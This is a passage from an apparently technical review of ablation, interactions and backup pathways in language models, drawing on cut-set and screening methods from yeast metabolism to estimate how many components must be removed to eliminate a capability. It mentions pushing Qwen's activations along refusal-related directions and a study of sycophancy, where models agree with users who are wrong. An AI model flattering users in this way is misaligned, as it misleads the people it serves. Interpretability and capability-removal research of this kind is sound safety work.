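Earlier researchers had described these layers as a chain in which each relies on the ones before it, except that layer 2 does not rely on layer 1. The negative interactions fit that description, but the positive ones suggest that layer 2 also partly duplicates layers 1 and 3. Ablating layer 1 reduced performance by 0.374 logits, ablating layer 2 reduced it by 0.517, and ablating both reduced it by 1.107, about 24% more than the sum. Layer 3 both relies on layer 2 and overlaps with it, so the score for that pair reflects only the net effect of the two relationships. All six interactions kept the same sign when the researchers ablated layers by substituting outputs from individual prompts instead of average outputs.

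Ablating more of a network can do less damage. On the name task, ablating the 26 heads of the known circuit lowered the right name's lead by 4.75 logits, and ablating the other 118 heads lowered it by 1.44. Ablating all 144 lowered it by only 3.68, and did less damage than ablating the circuit alone on 860 of the 1,000 prompt pairs.

Only attention heads carry information from one word to another. Replacing every head's output with its output from a different prompt therefore stops information about the two names from reaching the end of the sentence, so neither name should lead by much on average. Ablating only the circuit leaves the other heads in place, and they push the model towards the wrong name. Ablating those heads too therefore shifts the model back towards the right name, much as deleting a 22nd gene restored some growth in yeast that had lost 21 sugar transporters. Even when a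 large ablation fails to remove an ability, a smaller ablation within it might succeed.

### Pairs labelled "redundant"

Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, studied sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with people even when those people are wrong. They gave Gemma-2-9B-it, an open model from Google, 948 invented situations that put social pressure on it to agree, and told it to play various characters. They then ablated attention heads in six of the model's layers, one at a time and in groups.

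For a character who agrees in order to keep relationships warm, Jain and colleagues call two heads synergistic because ablating both disrupted the output much more than ablating either one alone. They call other pairs redundant because ablating both heads added little disruption beyond ablating one, and they attribute this to the heads compensating for each other.

Two heads that compensate for each other should show the opposite pattern. In yeast, a second loss that adds little harm usually suggests that two genes belong to the same pathway. In a network, it has several possible causes:

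- One head feeds the other, or a later component needs both.
- The first ablation has already done nearly all the damage that the measure can register.
- The two heads push the output in different directions, so their effects partly cancel.
- A third component can replace both heads, in which case ablating the pair does little and their interaction is close to zero.

Only the last of these involves a backup, which is outside the pair. This is plausible in Gemma, where ablating all of this character's highest-priority heads together produced less than 5% of the layer's causal effect, so other components may have been supplying much of the behaviour. Testing this would require ablating the pair along with candidates for the third component.

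Despite their label, the "redundant" pairs probably aren't backups for each other. The "synergistic" pair is the better candidate, but the way Jain and colleagues measured disruption makes that result hard to interpret too.

### How the measure can create an interaction

Jain and colleagues measured disruption with KL divergence, which describes how far one set of probabilities is from another and is zero if they are identical. It does not grow in proportion to the change in the logits. *Conditional Co-Ablation* derives an approximation for small changes:

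KL ≈ ½ Var(*v*)

where *v* is the list of changes to the logits, and Var is the same probability-weighted variance that conditional co-ablation uses to score heads. Doubling every change makes the KL divergence four times as large.

This can make two independent components appear to interact. Suppose one ablation changes the logits by *u*, another changes them by *v*, and ablating both changes them by exactly *u* + *v*. There is no interaction in the logits, but

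KL(joint) ≈ KL(*u*) + KL(*v*) + Cov(*u*, *v*)

where the covariance measures how far the two sets of changes agree. If the two ablations do equal damage and their changes have a correlation of ρ, the joint KL divergence is 1 + ρ times the sum:

| Correlation between the changes | Joint KL compared with the sum | Joint KL compared with one ablation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 times | 4 times |
| 0.5 | 1.5 times | 3 times |
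| 0 | equal | 2 times |
| −0.5 | half | equal |
| −1 | 0 | 0 |

None of the pairs in this table interact. For example, suppose a model gives two answers equal probability and each ablation shifts the balance between them by 0.2 logits in the same direction. Each ablation alone gives a KL divergence of 0.0050, and both together give 0.0199, about twice the sum of the separate values. A joint KL divergence of 1.74 times the sum would need a correlation of only 0.74. The ratio falls for large changes, to about 1.25 when each ablation shifts the balance by 4 logits.

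The comparison with a single ablation is even less informative. When two heads don't interact and ablating either does equal damage, ablating both would disrupt the output twice as much as ablating one if their effects were unrelated, and four times as much if they were identical. Heads that don't interact can therefore fit Jain and colleagues' description of synergy, or of redundancy if the heads' effects partly cancel.

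Calculating the interaction from the logits before measuring its size avoids the false result. Conditional co-ablation avoids it in a similar way, because a head that does not interact with the primary set causes the same logit changes whether the set is on or off.

### Counting changed answers

Measuring accuracy instead of logits can also create an interaction. In the earlier example of passive redundancy, two heads each added 2 logits to an answer that led by 3, so the answer changed only when both were removed. The interaction is the largest possible in accuracy, even though it is zero in logits because the two heads' effects simply add.

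*Vision-Default, Prior-Override* tested five models that answer questions about pictures. It showed them objects in the wrong colour, such as a blue strawberry, and asked what colour the object usually is. Between 2.5% and 4.8% of each model's attention heads favoured the remembered answer. Zeroing all of these heads together at the last token changed 68% to 96% of the answers from the remembered colour to the colour in the picture. When the question asked about the picture itself, the same ablation changed at most 7.5% of the answers.

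In Qwen-VL 7B, 85.5% of the answers that changed when the whole group of heads was ablated did not change when any single head was ablated. The heads may back each other up, or each may add a small independent amount to a total that must fall below a threshold before the answer changes. Counts of changed answers cannot distinguish these explanations. The difference matters for finding the heads, because ablating one head and measuring the logits reveals a small independent contribution but misses a head whose loss the others fully make up for.

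The samples were also small. The dataset has 469 pictures, and the researchers used only those on which the intact model answered both kinds of question correctly. Qwen-VL 7B gave the remembered colour for 55.7% of the recoloured pictures, so its sample had at most about 260 pictures. The smallest Qwen-VL model did so for 17.7%, so its sample had at most about 80.

Accuracy is a reasonable outcome to measure because a developer ultimately cares about the answers a model gives. But researchers who want to know why a joint ablation worked also need the logits.

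### Different parts, different interactions

Whether an effect counts as an interaction also depends on how researchers divide the network into parts. Erramilli showed this with Tracr, which turns a short program into the weights of a transformer, so researchers know in advance how the transformer computes its output. Two of the programs detect the letter A followed by B.

The same program was divided into parts in two ways. A model that added up the contributions of the parts predicted the detector's state perfectly when the parts included the finished detector. When the parts included only the current and previous letters, the additive model explained about half of the variance, and adding products of pairs of parts made the fit perfect again. A capability that takes two parts to remove under one division may take only one under another, so a count of parts means little unless the parts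 are specified.

However, Tracr models are poor stand-ins for trained ones. Vaidyanathan and colleagues checked 129 Tracr models for interactions between a component and the rest of the network, and found essentially none in 99. Tracr gives each variable its own space in the residual stream, so different parts rarely affect each other. A search method that works on such models may fail on networks with backups.

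The choice of comparison prompt also matters. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that the interaction between a component and the rest of the network depends on how far changing the prompt moves each of them, and on how sharply the later layers' response curves. If that response is linear, there is no interaction, however far they move.

For the name task, they ranked GPT-2 small's heads by noising and by denoising, two measures that differ by exactly this interaction. When the comparison prompt only swapped the two names, the rankings correlated at 0.919. When it used unrelated names with no repetition, the correlation fell to 0.509, and to 0.15 in GPT-2 medium. A comparison that changes too little can therefore make a network look more additive than it is.

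### When adding the effects is enough

In some experiments, adding up the effects of individual ablations predicts the effect of the joint ablation very well. Erramilli tested this on Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba, by measuring its tendency to refuse harmful requests. The measure compared the probability of four ways to begin a refusal with that of four ways to begin a helpful answer.

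The experiment pushed the model's internal activity along eight directions, one in each of eight layers, that separate harmful prompts from harmless ones, but it did not ablate anything. Erramilli fitted two formulas to pushes at two strengths, then tested them on 128 new combinations at a strength between those two, with 224 new prompts. The additive formula explained 98.29% of the variance. Adding terms for all 28 pairs of directions raised this to 98.35%, but the average error grew by about 0.3%. The uncertainty was wide enough that the pair terms could still have reduced the error by more than 5%.

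The name circuit was much less additive. Erramilli ran 239 ablations of combinations of name movers, backups and negative heads, using 256 pairs of names in one sentence frame. A formula that added the effects of the three groups explained 75.2% of the variance in held-out combinations. Including interactions between the groups raised this to 90.7%.

| Formula | Variance explained | Average error (logits) |
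|---|---|---|
| Additive | 75.2% | 0.386 |
| With name movers × backups | 77.4% | 0.377 |
| With name movers × negative heads | 88.7% | 0.259 |
| With all three pairs of groups | 90.7% | 0.236 |

Including the interaction between name movers and backups barely improved the predictions, although the interaction amounts to more than a logit when both groups are completely off. Few of the tested combinations came close to having both groups completely off, even though Erramilli included extra ones with at least two name movers off. A formula can therefore predict most combinations well and still miss a strong backup.

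The same could be true of refusal in Qwen, where the additive fit of 98% is an average over only the pushes that Erramilli tried. Pushing along a direction also leaves every component in place, so the experiment could not have revealed a backup that works only after the primary pathway has been removed.

Direct tests of interactions in larger models are scarce. The measurements of the name circuit and the year task all come from GPT-2 small, which has 124 million parameters, and use sentences built from a few templates. The copying test in *Conditional Co-Ablation* included models with up to 8 billion parameters, but it compared the damage from ablating the chosen heads jointly with the damage from ablating random groups, rather than with the sum of the damages from ablating each chosen head alone. It therefore does not show whether the chosen heads back each other up.

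## How many parts must be removed at once

The smallest number of removals that will abolish an ability depends on how the pathways that can carry it overlap.

Suppose a network can produce an answer through A and B together, B and C together, or D and E together. Each of these pathways is sufficient, meaning that it works even when the others are off. Reliably preventing the answer requires removing at least one component from every sufficient pathway.

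| Removed | A and B | B and C | D and E | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | broken | broken | works | survives |
| A, D | broken | works | broken | survives |
| B, D | broken | broken | broken | lost |
| A, C, D | broken | broken | broken | lost |

A hitting set contains at least one element from every set in a collection. A minimal cut set is a hitting set of the pathways from which no component can be left out. This network has four: B and D; B and E; A, C and D; and A, C and E. The smallest have two components, but the sets with three are also minimal, because putting any one component back restores a pathway. Someone who starts by removing A will have to remove at least three components, when two would have been enough.

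### Why the smallest set is hard to find

Repeatedly removing the component shared by the most remaining pathways can remove more components than necessary. For example, suppose component A belongs to pathways 1, 2 and 3, B belongs to 4, 5 and 6, and X belongs to 2, 3, 4 and 5. This strategy removes X first because it belongs to the most pathways. That leaves pathways 1 and 6, which have no components in common, so two more must be removed, for a total of three. Removing only A and B would have broken all six pathways.

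Finding the smallest hitting set is NP-complete. In the worst case, the work required by every known method grows explosively with the size of the network, although modern solvers handle many practical cases well. Listing the pathways can be even harder. Imielinski and Belta note that a complete list could not be made for metabolic networks with more than about 300 reactions. They worked from fragments of pathways instead, but this method missed 99 of the 215 cut sets that they found by testing every single and double removal.

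The relationship between pathways and cut sets can also hold for neural networks. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) consider circuits that reproduce a model's output within a chosen tolerance. They prove that the smallest removal that breaks this match is the smallest hitting set of all such circuits, and that the smallest such circuit is the smallest hitting set of all the removals that break the match. In small image classifiers, they tested removals of up to three parts and used those that broke the match to calculate a lower limit on the size of the smallest circuit. Some of the circuits they found by other means were that size. However, a removal can push the output outside the tolerance without eliminating an ability, so their cut sets may be smaller than the ones a developer needs.

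The condition is that adding parts to a working circuit never breaks it. An example from Hadad and colleagues shows how this can fail. Three parts of a network output the bits *x*₂, *x*₁ and *x*₁, and the network combines them with XOR. Two equal bits cancel under XOR, so the result is *x*₂. Removing one copy of *x*₁ makes the result wrong because the other copy no longer cancels, but removing both copies restores the correct result.

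In a network like this, a removal can abolish an ability even though a pathway sufficient for it remains intact, because another component interferes with that pathway. This is close to masking, since disabling the interfering component restores the ability. GPT-2 small showed a mild version on the name task, where ablating all 144 heads did less damage than ablating the 26 heads of the known circuit. A developer who wants the ability gone should therefore aim to disable every sufficient pathway, even if a smaller removal already lowers the test score.

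### Copies, thresholds and bottlenecks

The number of parts that must be removed depends on which steps the pathways share, as well as on how many pathways there are. Removing one step is enough to disable a thousand pathways if they all run through it, but three pathways with no steps in common require three removals.

| Arrangement | Fewest removals | Number of smallest cut sets |
|---|---|---|
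| One pathway with *m* parts | 1 | *m* |
| *r* separate pathways with *m* parts each | *r* | *m*ʳ |
| *r* pathways that share a single step | 1 | 1 |
| Any *k* of *n* parts are enough | *n* − *k* + 1 | ways to choose *n* − *k* + 1 parts from *n* |

The last row follows from counting the remaining parts. After *n* − *k* removals, *k* parts remain and the ability still works, but one more removal leaves too few for it to work.

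This arrangement can arise whenever components add to a total that has to reach a threshold. Suppose ten heads each add 0.5 logits to an answer. On a prompt where the answer needs 3 logits to win, any six heads are enough, so five must be removed to prevent it. If another prompt requires only 1 logit, any two heads are enough, so nine must be removed. Because the number depends on the prompt, a developer has to plan for the one where the answer needs the fewest logits.

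Sandoval (2025), in *Even Heads Fix Odd Errors*, reported a sharp threshold of this kind in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The model said 9.11 is bigger than 9.8 when asked in a question-and-answer format, but it answered correctly when the prompt had a simpler format. Sandoval copied attention patterns in layer 10 alone from a correct run into a failing one. Copying the patterns of any eight of the layer's sixteen even-numbered heads corrected the answer. Copying seven or fewer never did, and no combination of odd-numbered heads helped.

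If the same rule applied to removal, eliminating the correct answer would require removing 16 − 8 + 1 = 9 heads. Any nine of the sixteen would do, which gives 11,440 minimal cut sets. Removing eight or fewer would have no effect. These figures are calculated, because Sandoval measured how many heads it takes to repair an error and didn't measure how many a working model can lose and still answer correctly.

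The threshold itself is also doubtful. In the introduction, Sandoval writes that the repair needs all 32 heads and that no smaller group helps even partly, which contradicts the main result. One figure shows a 100% success rate for single even-numbered heads. Sandoval describes testing every combination of heads 50 times, which would take more than 640,000 runs for the groups of eight alone, but reports about 3,000 trials in total. The model always picked its most probable token, so repeating a prompt adds almost no evidence. It got two of five pairs of numbers wrong, and the repair worked on only one of those. A transformer's design does not distinguish even-numbered heads from odd-numbered ones, so such a clean split between them would be very surprising. The report is a convenient example of the arithmetic but poor evidence that language models contain thresholds like this.

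The worm *C. elegans* provides clearer examples, though these too are predictions. Towlson and Barabási used its wiring to calculate how many muscles the nervous system could control independently when something touches the worm. One group of four muscles receives connections from only six neurons. Controlling four muscles independently takes four separate signals, so any four of the six neurons are enough, and removing any three means the worm can control only three of the muscles independently. This group accounts for 20 of the 46 critical triplets. In another group, four neurons drive two muscles. Any two of the four are enough, so three must again be removed to reduce the number of muscles the worm can control independently.

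Sets of neurons that are critical only when removed together are rare. Removing a pair of the worm's neurons reduced control of its muscles for 5,428 of the 38,781 possible pairs, but nearly all of those pairs included a neuron that was critical by itself. Only 57 pairs, or one in 680, depended on losing both neurons, not counting the trivial case of removing both neurons that sense touch at the worm's rear. For triplets, the rate was one in 78,000. Reduced control here means losing independent control of one or two of 89 muscles, so the worm would still be able to move after losing a critical triplet.

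### How deep the backups go in metabolism

Computer models of metabolism list a cell's chemical reactions and calculate whether the cell can still make everything it needs to grow after parts are removed. Researchers can remove far more parts at once in these models than in laboratory experiments.

In Imielinski and Belta's *E. coli* model, the supply of the amino acid threonine continues after the removal of any one or two reactions when food is plentiful. One minimal cut set for threonine has five reactions: three that import it and the final steps of two ways to make it. One of those final steps needs acetaldehyde, and replacing that step in the set with four reactions that supply acetaldehyde gives a set of eight. Substitutions like this produce 10,655 minimal cut sets for threonine from a network of 41 reactions, and 9,725 of those sets have eight or more reactions.

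The set of five stops the supply of threonine just as well as a set of eight, so a long list of large cut sets doesn't mean that a function is hard to eliminate.

Imielinski and Belta removed 250,000 random sets of ten reactions, and 52% of the sets stopped growth. Each fatal set contained at least one of just 223 minimal cut sets, none with more than three reactions. Random damage usually kills the cell through one of these small cut sets before it disables any backup that takes more removals.

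Samal and Jain (2008), in *The regulatory network of E. coli metabolism as a Boolean dynamical system*, found a similar pattern by removing genes one after another. They started with a model of 583 genes and removed genes at random until it could not grow on any of 81 different media. After 1,000 such sequences, the number of sequences that ended at the *n*th removal roughly followed

*f*(*n*) ∝ exp(−*n*/12.1)

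With this distribution, each removal has about an 8% chance of being fatal, however many genes are already gone. This is roughly what one would expect if about 50 of the 583 genes were individually essential and losing any of the others hardly mattered. If cells usually died because their backups ran out, the risk should rise with each removal. The model survived about 12 random removals on average, but someone who knew which genes were essential could kill it by removing one of them.

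### The probability of failure

Libiseller-Egger, Coltman and colleagues (2020), in *Environmental flexibility does not explain metabolic robustness*, measure resistance to random damage with a single number, the probability of failure. If each of *r* reactions fails independently with probability *p*, then

*F* = Σ *w*(*d*) *f*(*d*)

where the sum runs from *d* = 1 to *r*, *w*(*d*) is the probability that exactly *d* reactions fail, and *f*(*d*) is the share of all sets of *d* reactions whose loss is fatal.

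Their example is a network of six reactions. One is essential, two pairs are minimal cut sets, and so are two triples. With *p* = 0.1, the probability of failure builds up like this:

| Cut sets included | *F* |
|---|---|
| The essential reaction | 0.100 |
| The essential reaction and both pairs | 0.118 |
| All five cut sets | 0.119 |

The triples hardly matter because the probability that all three reactions fail at the same time is only *p*³, or 0.001. This makes the measure practical for large networks. Libiseller-Egger and colleagues applied it to 489 models of bacteria and fungi using only the cut sets with up to three reactions. They set *p* at 0.0001, where the number of essential reactions multiplied by *p* already gives a good estimate. They also calculated the largest possible error by assuming that every loss of four or more reactions not already known to be fatal was fatal. For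 one *E. coli* model, this error peaked at a *p* of about 0.003 and quickly approached zero below 0.0005.

The approximation works for random failures, but a developer removes components deliberately. Suppose an ability needs any eight of sixteen heads, and each head fails independently with probability 0.1. The ability fails only if at least nine heads fail, which has a probability of about 6 in a million. A calculation that used only cut sets of up to three heads would give a probability of zero. That error is negligible for an engineer studying random faults, but a developer relying on the calculation would not learn that removing nine heads eliminates the ability.

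### Growth is easier to stop than its parts

A cell stops growing if it loses the ability to make just one of the substances it needs, so the least protected substance determines how many removals it takes to stop growth. Deutscher, Meilijson and colleagues (2008), in *Can single knockouts accurately single out gene functions?*, compared growth with the production of 41 individual substances in a 619-gene model of yeast.

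Single knockouts revealed 131 genes that contributed to growth, and multiple knockouts raised the number to 215. But the 101 genes that were essential by themselves accounted for about 95% of the total contribution, which was calculated from the effects of removing each gene both from the intact network and after other genes had been removed. For some individual substances, single knockouts revealed only 20% of the contributing genes.

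Deutscher and colleagues also looked for lethal sets of different sizes, counting only sets with no smaller lethal set inside them. They tested every pair of nonessential genes and samples of 2 million triples and 2 million quadruples. The number of lethal sets rose with set size, reaching roughly 200,000 for quadruples, while the share of combinations that were lethal fell. An earlier study of yeast metabolism searched sets of up to eight genes. It found that 74% of genes had a role in some essential process, compared with 13% based on single knockouts.

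A dangerous capability could resemble either case. Planning and carrying out a long procedure may be like growth, because it needs many separate skills and fails if one of them is missing. A developer could then look for the skill with the fewest backups. Recalling one well-known fact may be more like producing one substance, because many routes lead to the same result. The comparison with growth is limited, though, because a person using the model might supply the missing skill and make the procedure work again.

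### Cutting the facts that support a fact

Cut sets can also consist of facts instead of components. If the fact that Ron and Ginny Weasley are siblings is removed from a model, the model may still encode that Arthur Weasley is the father of both, and can infer from this that they are siblings. The pathways are chains of remaining facts that together imply the removed one.

Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Making LLMs Truly Forget*, developed a method called DUMIC (Deep Unlearning via Minimum Inferential Cuts) to break these chains. For each target fact, it works as follows:

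1. Start from the subject of the fact, such as Ron, and ask the model for related facts. Collect the names in its answer, and add names decoded from the activity in its middle layers.
2. Ask the model how each name is related to the subject, then repeat the search from each related name until a chain reaches the object, Ginny, or becomes too long.
3. Have a language model judge whether the facts in each chain really imply the target, and discard the chains that do not. Use multiple-choice questions to drop any facts that the original model doesn't know.
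4. Give each remaining fact a cost equal to the model's confidence in it, and find the cheapest set of facts that blocks every route from subject to object.
5. Train the model to forget the target and the facts in this set, using an ordinary unlearning method.

For example, suppose the model assigns 90% confidence to Arthur being Ron's father and 60% to his being Ginny's. For their mother, Molly, the figures are 80% and 70%. The cut with the lowest total confidence removes the two facts about Ginny's parents, for a total of 0.6 + 0.7 = 1.3. Choosing cuts this way favours keeping the facts with the highest confidence.

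Step 4 avoids the difficulty of the general hitting-set problem because the chains are routes between two points in a network. Standard algorithms quickly find the least that must be removed to block all such routes. But the combined network may contain extra routes, made of pieces from different chains, that do not imply the target. DUMIC blocks these too, so it may remove more than necessary.

The researchers tested DUMIC on facts from the Harry Potter books, using the 100 facts with the most supporting chains in each model. Their main score measures how much each chain's weakest fact lost in confidence, where 0 means no change and 1 means that the chain is broken. They also checked how many answers about nearby facts stayed the same. These are the results with a version of negative preference optimization that also trains on text the model should keep:

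| Facts unlearned | Qwen3.5-27B: chains broken | Qwen3.5-27B: nearby answers unchanged | Gemma4-31B: chains broken | Gemma4-31B: nearby answers unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targets only | 0.555 | 0.948 | 0.387 | 0.926 |
| Targets and all supporting facts | 0.947 | 0.613 | 0.999 | 0.196 |
| Targets and the cut | 0.883 | 0.891 | 0.583 | 0.844 |

In Qwen, the cut was almost as effective as removing every supporting fact and did much less damage. It worked less well in Gemma, where scores ranged from 0.49 to 0.70 across five unlearning methods, compared with 0.88 to 0.94 in Qwen. Unlearning only the targets also broke many chains, so part of each score probably reflects general damage to related facts rather than the choice of cut.

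Choosing the right facts works only if the training removes them. When the researchers trained Qwen with low-rank adaptation, which adjusts a small set of added weights, the method in the table scored −0.05 even with the cut. The supporting facts had become slightly stronger on average.

DUMIC also depends on finding the chains. After the search and the checks, 96% of the targets in Qwen and 93% in Gemma had at least one valid chain, but a target can have many. For Gemma, DUMIC kept 1,376 chains, compared with 2,794 from a search of a reference map of the books' facts. For Qwen, it kept 2,618, compared with 3,197. Any chain that DUMIC misses may stay intact. When the number of targets in Qwen rose from 50 to 200, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.73, and Wang and colleagues suggest that missed chains may partly explain the drop.

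An incomplete list of attention-head pathways would cause the same problem. The smallest set of parts whose removal breaks every known pathway can't be larger than the smallest set that breaks all pathways, and it may be much smaller. The size of the first set is therefore a lower limit on how many parts a developer must remove.

The number of facts cut is also a poor guide to the number of network components involved. Each fact in a chain may have several pathways inside the network, and unlearning may mask the fact without removing it. The main score measures confidence in the supporting facts, not whether the model can still work out the target. A user could also type a missing fact into the prompt, so if the facts that support a dangerous procedure are in ordinary textbooks, cutting one of them may delay a determined user by only a few minutes.

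### Setting limits for a language model

These figures don't transfer to language models. The metabolic models treat each reaction as present or absent, while ablating an attention head may only lower a logit. But the same reasoning can set limits on how many parts must be removed at once for a particular ability, model and set of prompts.

If removing a set of parts together eliminates a capability, the size of that set is an upper limit on how many parts must be removed. For copying in GPT-2 medium, one such limit is 47 heads. A failed removal gives much less information, because a different set of the same size might still work.

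Researchers could set a lower limit on the number of removals by looking for pathways that share no components and are each sufficient for the capability. If they found four, they would have to remove at least four components, because no single removal could break two of the pathways. One way to find such pathways is to repeat the animacy study's search for a replacement circuit until no more are found.

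A correct lower limit on how many parts must be removed can still be far below the true number. Suppose any eight of sixteen attention heads are enough to produce a capability. The heads divide into at most two separate pathways of eight, which gives a lower limit of two, but nine heads must be removed to leave fewer than eight.

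## How many tests a screen needs

The number of tests a screen needs depends on how many components the network has and how many must be removed together. The table gives the number of possible sets of components for GPT-2 small, the open model Llama-3.1-8B, and an imaginary network divided into 10,000 components.

| Components removed together | 144 heads (GPT-2 small) | 1,024 heads (Llama-3.1-8B) | 10,000 components |
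|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10,296 | 523,776 | 49,995,000 |
| 3 | 487,344 | 178,433,024 | about 167 billion |
| 4 | 17,178,876 | about 46 billion | about 416 trillion |
| 5 | 481,008,528 | about 9.3 trillion | about 830 quadrillion |

Suppose one test, meaning one joint ablation measured on a batch of prompts, takes a second on one machine. Testing every triple of heads would then take 5.6 days for GPT-2 small and almost six years for Llama. Testing every triple of 10,000 components would take about 5,300 years, and 10,000 is a modest number, since GPT-2 small has 36,864 neurons in its MLP layers alone. With a thousand machines, testing every set of four heads in GPT-2 small would take about five hours, but testing the triples of 10,000 components would still take about five years.

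### What a random sample can rule out

A researcher who can't test every triple can test a random sample. Suppose a share *h* of all triples would abolish the ability if removed. The chance that *N* random triples include none of them is (1 − *h*)ᴺ. Setting this chance to 5% gives the largest *h* that is still compatible, at 95% confidence, with finding nothing:

*h* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*N*) ≈ 3/*N*

After 10,000 random triples without a hit, *h*, the share of triples that would abolish the ability, could still be as high as 0.03%. In GPT-2 small, that is about 146 triples. If each test also misses 40% of true hits, as the yeast screen of triples may have done, there could be about 244. In a network with 10,000 components, there could be about 50 million after the same result, even if the tests missed no hits.

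To have a 95% chance of including one particular triple in a random sample, a researcher must test 95% of all triples, or about 463,000 in GPT-2 small. If each test misses 40% of true hits, testing every triple once gives only a 60% chance of detection, and reaching 95% takes four complete passes, or nearly two million tests. The four-pass figure assumes that misses are independent across passes, but if the prompts never activate the backup, every pass will miss it.

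Sampling works better when each pathway has many heads whose removal would break it. If three separate pathways have five essential heads each, removing one head from each pathway can disable all three in 125 ways. About 11,700 random triples of heads would have a 95% chance of including at least one of those combinations. Backups that consist of a single head are much harder to find by sampling.

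### False alarms and missed hits

Even if no three heads in GPT-2 small interacted, testing every triple at the usual threshold of *p* below 0.05 would produce about 24,000 false alarms. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests, lowering it to about one in ten million. This stricter threshold requires more data. Suppose an interaction averages 0.2 logits and varies between prompts with a standard deviation of 1 logit. A test with 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting this interaction, needs about 200 prompts at the usual threshold and about 950 at the corrected one.

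A researcher can run fewer tests by screening every triple at the usual threshold, then retesting the hits three times on new prompts and dropping any that fail. On average, about three false alarms would pass all four rounds, and the retests would add only 5% to the number of tests. But real hits also have to pass every round, so if each round detects 90% of them, only 66% pass all four.

The retests need new prompts because repeating the same ablation on the same text usually gives identical results. Geneticists can learn from an exact repeat because yeast colonies vary even under the same conditions.

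Measuring an interaction is also noisier than measuring damage. A pair interaction combines three measurements of damage, and a three-way interaction combines seven. If the errors are independent and equally large, the error in an interaction among *k* parts is √(2ᵏ − 1) times the error in one measurement, which is 1.7 times for a pair, 2.6 for a triple and 5.6 for a set of five. In the yeast screen, the correlation between repeated measurements of triple mutants fell from about 0.9 to between 0.74 and 0.81 after Kuzmin and colleagues subtracted the effects of single and double mutants.

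Repeating a screen does not necessarily reduce missed hits. When Kuzmin and colleagues ran their pair screens twice instead of once, the reported interactions became more reliable, but the share of real interactions they detected fell from about 40% to 38%. For a developer looking for backups, it makes sense to start with a loose threshold, because a missed backup may leave a dangerous ability in the model, while a false alarm only leads to a retest.

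### Removing one head per round

An adaptive search uses each result to choose the next test. In the simplest version, a researcher ablates each head on its own, permanently removes the one whose ablation does the most damage, and repeats the process with the remaining heads. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, so finding five this way takes 710 tests over five rounds, compared with 481 million for testing every set of five.

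*Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* compares this search with a single round in Llama-3.1-8B. In the single round, the researchers tested each of the model's 1,024 heads alone, then removed the five whose removal did the most damage. This lowered the model's scores by 47.9 points on school mathematics problems and 59.9 points on a test of swearing. Choosing the heads over five rounds took 5,120 tests and increased the losses to 55.4 and 87.5 points. Retesting after each removal found more damaging sets, as one would expect if some heads become important only after others are gone.

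Conditional co-ablation first removes a known primary set, so it needs only one round. For the three name movers in GPT-2 small, *Conditional Co-Ablation* uses two baseline runs and two runs for each of the other 141 heads, or 284 runs in total. Testing each of those heads with each name mover separately would take 423 joint ablations and would still miss interactions among three or more heads.

Adaptive searches work only if each useful removal causes detectable damage or changes how much the other heads matter. When three paths are interchangeable, removing one has no effect that testing single heads can detect. If the researcher had already removed one of the paths, testing pairs of heads in every round would solve this problem, but it would take about 10,000 tests per round and would still fail if there were a fourth interchangeable path.

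Another approach is to add the parts in many random orders and record how much each one improves performance when added (Shamail and McWhite, 2025, *A General Algorithm for Detecting Higher-Order Interactions via Random Sequential Additions*). If two parts are redundant, only the first one added helps. If each needs the other, the benefit appears when the second one is added. Each pair gets a score from −1, for parts that work only together, to +1, for parts that can replace each other.

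For GPT-2 small, each order would take 144 runs, so a hundred orders would take 14,400. Shamail and McWhite tested the method only on invented data, where a prediction can improve steadily as variables are added. A transformer with most of its heads missing may do nothing useful, and then many of the runs would be uninformative.

### Short lists of suspects

Geneticists avoid many tests by focusing on duplicate genes, and a network screen could do the same with heads that have related jobs. A list of 20 heads has 1,140 triples and 15,504 sets of five. GPT-2 small has three name movers and eight known backups, so a researcher could test every combination of removals in 2,048 runs and find interactions among any number of these heads.

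Even a complete screen of a list can find a set of heads only if the list includes every head in the set. The top 20 heads chosen by conditional co-ablation included six of the eight known backups, or 75%. If a list has a 75% chance of including each relevant head, and these chances are independent, it includes all three members of a triple 42% of the time and all five members of a set of five 24% of the time.

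A representative sample of the whole network avoids relying on guesses about function, but choosing one may require a large screen first. Kuzmin and colleagues used the existing map of yeast gene pairs to choose the strains in their reduced array. About 200 strains were enough for the best match to the full map's groups of related genes, and they repeated the selection six times to cover more of the biology in detail. Choosing heads in GPT-2 small this way would require a map of all 10,296 pairs, which would be feasible, but a map for 10,000 components would take 50 million tests.

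### Removing many heads in one test

Ablating ten heads together tests 45 pairs and 120 triples at once. If the ability survives, then none of those pairs or triples can abolish it, assuming that removing more heads never restores an ability. This method is called group testing, and mathematicians have studied it since the 1940s. In the original problem, a test shows whether a group contains at least one faulty item, as when a laboratory mixes blood samples and tests the mixture.

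A search for backups requires a harder version of the problem, in which a test is positive only if the group contains every member of some hidden set. *Non-adaptive Learning of Random Hypergraphs with Queries* (Austhof, Reyzin and Tani, 2025) studies the case where the researcher must choose all the tests in advance. The researcher can then run many tests at once, on different machines, but can't use the results of some to choose others. For some arrangements of hidden pairs, the number of tests must grow at least as fast as the smaller of *m*² log *n* and *n*², where *m* is the number of hidden pairs and *n* is the number of items.

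If the hidden sets are scattered at random, far fewer tests are enough. Austhof and colleagues' lower limit is approximately *m* log₂(1/*s*), where *m* is the number of hidden sets and *s* is the chance that any given set is one of them. For 20 hidden triples among GPT-2 small's 144 heads, this comes to about 290 tests, compared with 487,344 for testing each triple separately. The formula is for very large networks, so 290 is only a rough guide. Backups may also come in blocks, as they do in yeast, in which case they would not be randomly scattered.

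The size of each test is a more serious problem. Austhof and colleagues pick the items in each test at random, with a probability high enough to give the test a reasonable chance of containing a hidden set. With 20 hidden triples, a test that is positive about half the time would remove roughly a third of the heads. Mixing a third of the chemicals on a shelf might be harmless if none of them react, but a language model that has lost a third of its heads may fail at everything.

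Covering arrays lead to the same difficulty. A covering array is a list of tests, originally designed for checking software, in which every set of *k* parts appears in every combination of on and off. Finding sets whose removal abolishes an ability requires only the combination with all *k* parts off. The table gives the number of random tests needed for a 95% chance that every pair or triple of GPT-2 small's heads is off together at least once. These numbers are calculated, and a carefully constructed list could be shorter.

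| Share of heads off in each test | Tests to cover every pair | Tests to cover every triple |
|---|---|---|
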